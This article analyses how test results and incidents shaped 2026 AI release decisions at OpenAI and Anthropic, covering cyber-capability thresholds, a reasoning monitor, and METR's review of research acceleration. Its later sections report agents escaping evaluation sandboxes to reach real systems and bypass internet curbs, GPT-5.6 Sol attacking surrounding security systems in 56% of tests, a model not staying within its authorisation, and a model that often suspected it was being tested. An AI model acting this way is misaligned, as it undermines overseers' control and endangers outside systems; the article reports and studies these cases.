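OpenAI had already begun planning as though each new model could reach High, because capture-the-flag scores were rising. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first to pass all three benchmarks. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but couldn't rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

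The new model passed 12 of 15 cyber-range scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its CTF score was the same, and its CVE-Bench score rose only from 87% to 90%. Yet OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the three-point rise amounts to about three more successful attempts out of 102. If OpenAI based the change of level on CVE-Bench, it relied on this small difference, measured on a version of the benchmark with known grading faults.

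Irregular's tests for the system card don't show a clear jump either. GPT-5.3-Codex found and exploited vulnerabilities in 72% of attempts, against 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2, though Irregular used a different scaffold for the comparison. Irregular calls the High label a "conservative deployment posture". That description seems right, and a precautionary rule has to apply to some model first.

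The label led to conditions on the release but no stated delay. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automatic monitors sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Logged-in users still had the advanced hacking abilities by default. People who used them often had to verify their identity to keep them.

### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, a test result affected development before release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company concluded the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

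By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

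Experts also gave Astra a well-defended browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. These attacks are much stronger evidence than a perfect benchmark score, because the flaws were real and nobody could have published the solutions. They still don't quite meet the definition, which requires success against "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge that success on the systems Astra tried would carry over to others.

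OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The public version refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first gave the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The new safeguards can also shorten the time agents work unsupervised. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and stops actions that look unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms could interrupt long-running tasks, even those unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review the action before the agent continues, while a task run through the API stops.

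The monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer run. If it wrongly stopped an agent once in every 20 hours of work on average, it would interrupt fewer than 1% of ten-minute runs but about a third of eight-hour runs. OpenAI doesn't give the actual rate.

### One model, two versions

Anthropic also restricts access to a model's hacking ability while still releasing the model. In June 2026, it released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that without safeguards, the model's cyber abilities could cause serious damage. In Fable 5, the public version, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests on some sensitive topics. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

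Anthropic says it set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The test results therefore led Anthropic to restrict public access to some abilities, but the safeguards also let it release the rest sooner.

The company has since loosened them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. Fewer false alarms also make a better product, so safety and commercial reasons are hard to separate.

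### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for automated AI research, which is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. The policy defines doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress.

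Ordinary benchmarks have become less useful for ruling this out. According to a thread shared by the forum user wunan, Anthropic's research tests were all close to saturation and left little evidence against a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic also asked its staff how much its models helped them. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claims about research risk. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

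To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into an index modelled on Epoch AI's and tracks how fast it rises. On 5 November, METR published an estimate from this index that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

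The interval includes two, so it can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The result also depends on which models are counted. METR included unreleased models, so its figure was higher than the factor of 1.7 given earlier in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look too impressive.

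METR had other evidence, including about 15 staff interviews and data on training and computing power. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what drives the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

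The same problem affected Anthropic's August risk report. Its public version said AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. These measurements are far too imprecise to tell 1.97 from 2, so staff had to decide how cautious to be.

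On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's report left no basis for claiming this confidently. A day later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to say that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

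Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Using forecasts also makes sense, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research has happened. But the forecasts aren't public. METR's report may have influenced the decision, though an amendment dated 2 November, three days before METR published, already said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

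Crossing it mainly commits Anthropic to internal measures, such as recording critical development work and using AI to monitor staff and models for suspicious behaviour. It did not stop the release of Mythos 5.2.

### Incidents and tests of behaviour

Other decisions in 2026 followed from what agents did. During cyber evaluations at both companies, agents reached real systems outside the tests. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and Astra's early test results as reasons for strengthening its safeguards, so the longer delay can't be attributed to either alone.

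Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Mythos 5.1, citing the incidents, but still released the model.

OpenAI turned its incident into a test that gave agents very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests that instructed it to develop attacks, while Astra never did. Astra's result was encouraging, but even zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Agents may also behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other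 recent Claude models, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models because of an incident in a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A test result held back this release, but the test measured the model's behaviour rather than its ability.

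### How often did a score change a release?

| Decision in 2026 | Main reason given or reported | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Benchmark results | Released with monitoring and identity checks for some users |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 split | Hacking ability | Public version restricted |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | Incident | Some training delayed by two weeks |
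| GPT-6 Astra treated as Critical | Benchmarks and expert tests | Parts of the release delayed, advanced hacking limited |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations stopped | Incidents | Tests and some training delayed by weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident | Training and tool use stopped for top models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Tests of behaviour | October release cancelled |
| Anthropic's research threshold met | Forecasts and rate of progress | No release known to have changed |

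Capability tests changed the terms of three releases in this table and helped delay one of them, but all three models reached the public. Incidents were the main cause of the pauses, and a test of behaviour led to the only cancellation. No company cited a time horizon as the reason for any of these decisions.

The count is rough because it includes only public decisions, and a company might spend another month on a model after a worrying test without announcing it. Still, the evidence linking tests to restrictions is better than the evidence that METR's chart pushes developers toward longer runs. OpenAI named the results that changed its treatment of Astra and acted within days.

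Commercial reasons for delaying or restricting a model are the hardest to count, because a company that delays a model to save computing power, or to avoid competing with its own products, has little reason to announce it. A company may also restrict a model for several reasons at once, since a serious hacking incident would drive away customers as well as harm the victims.
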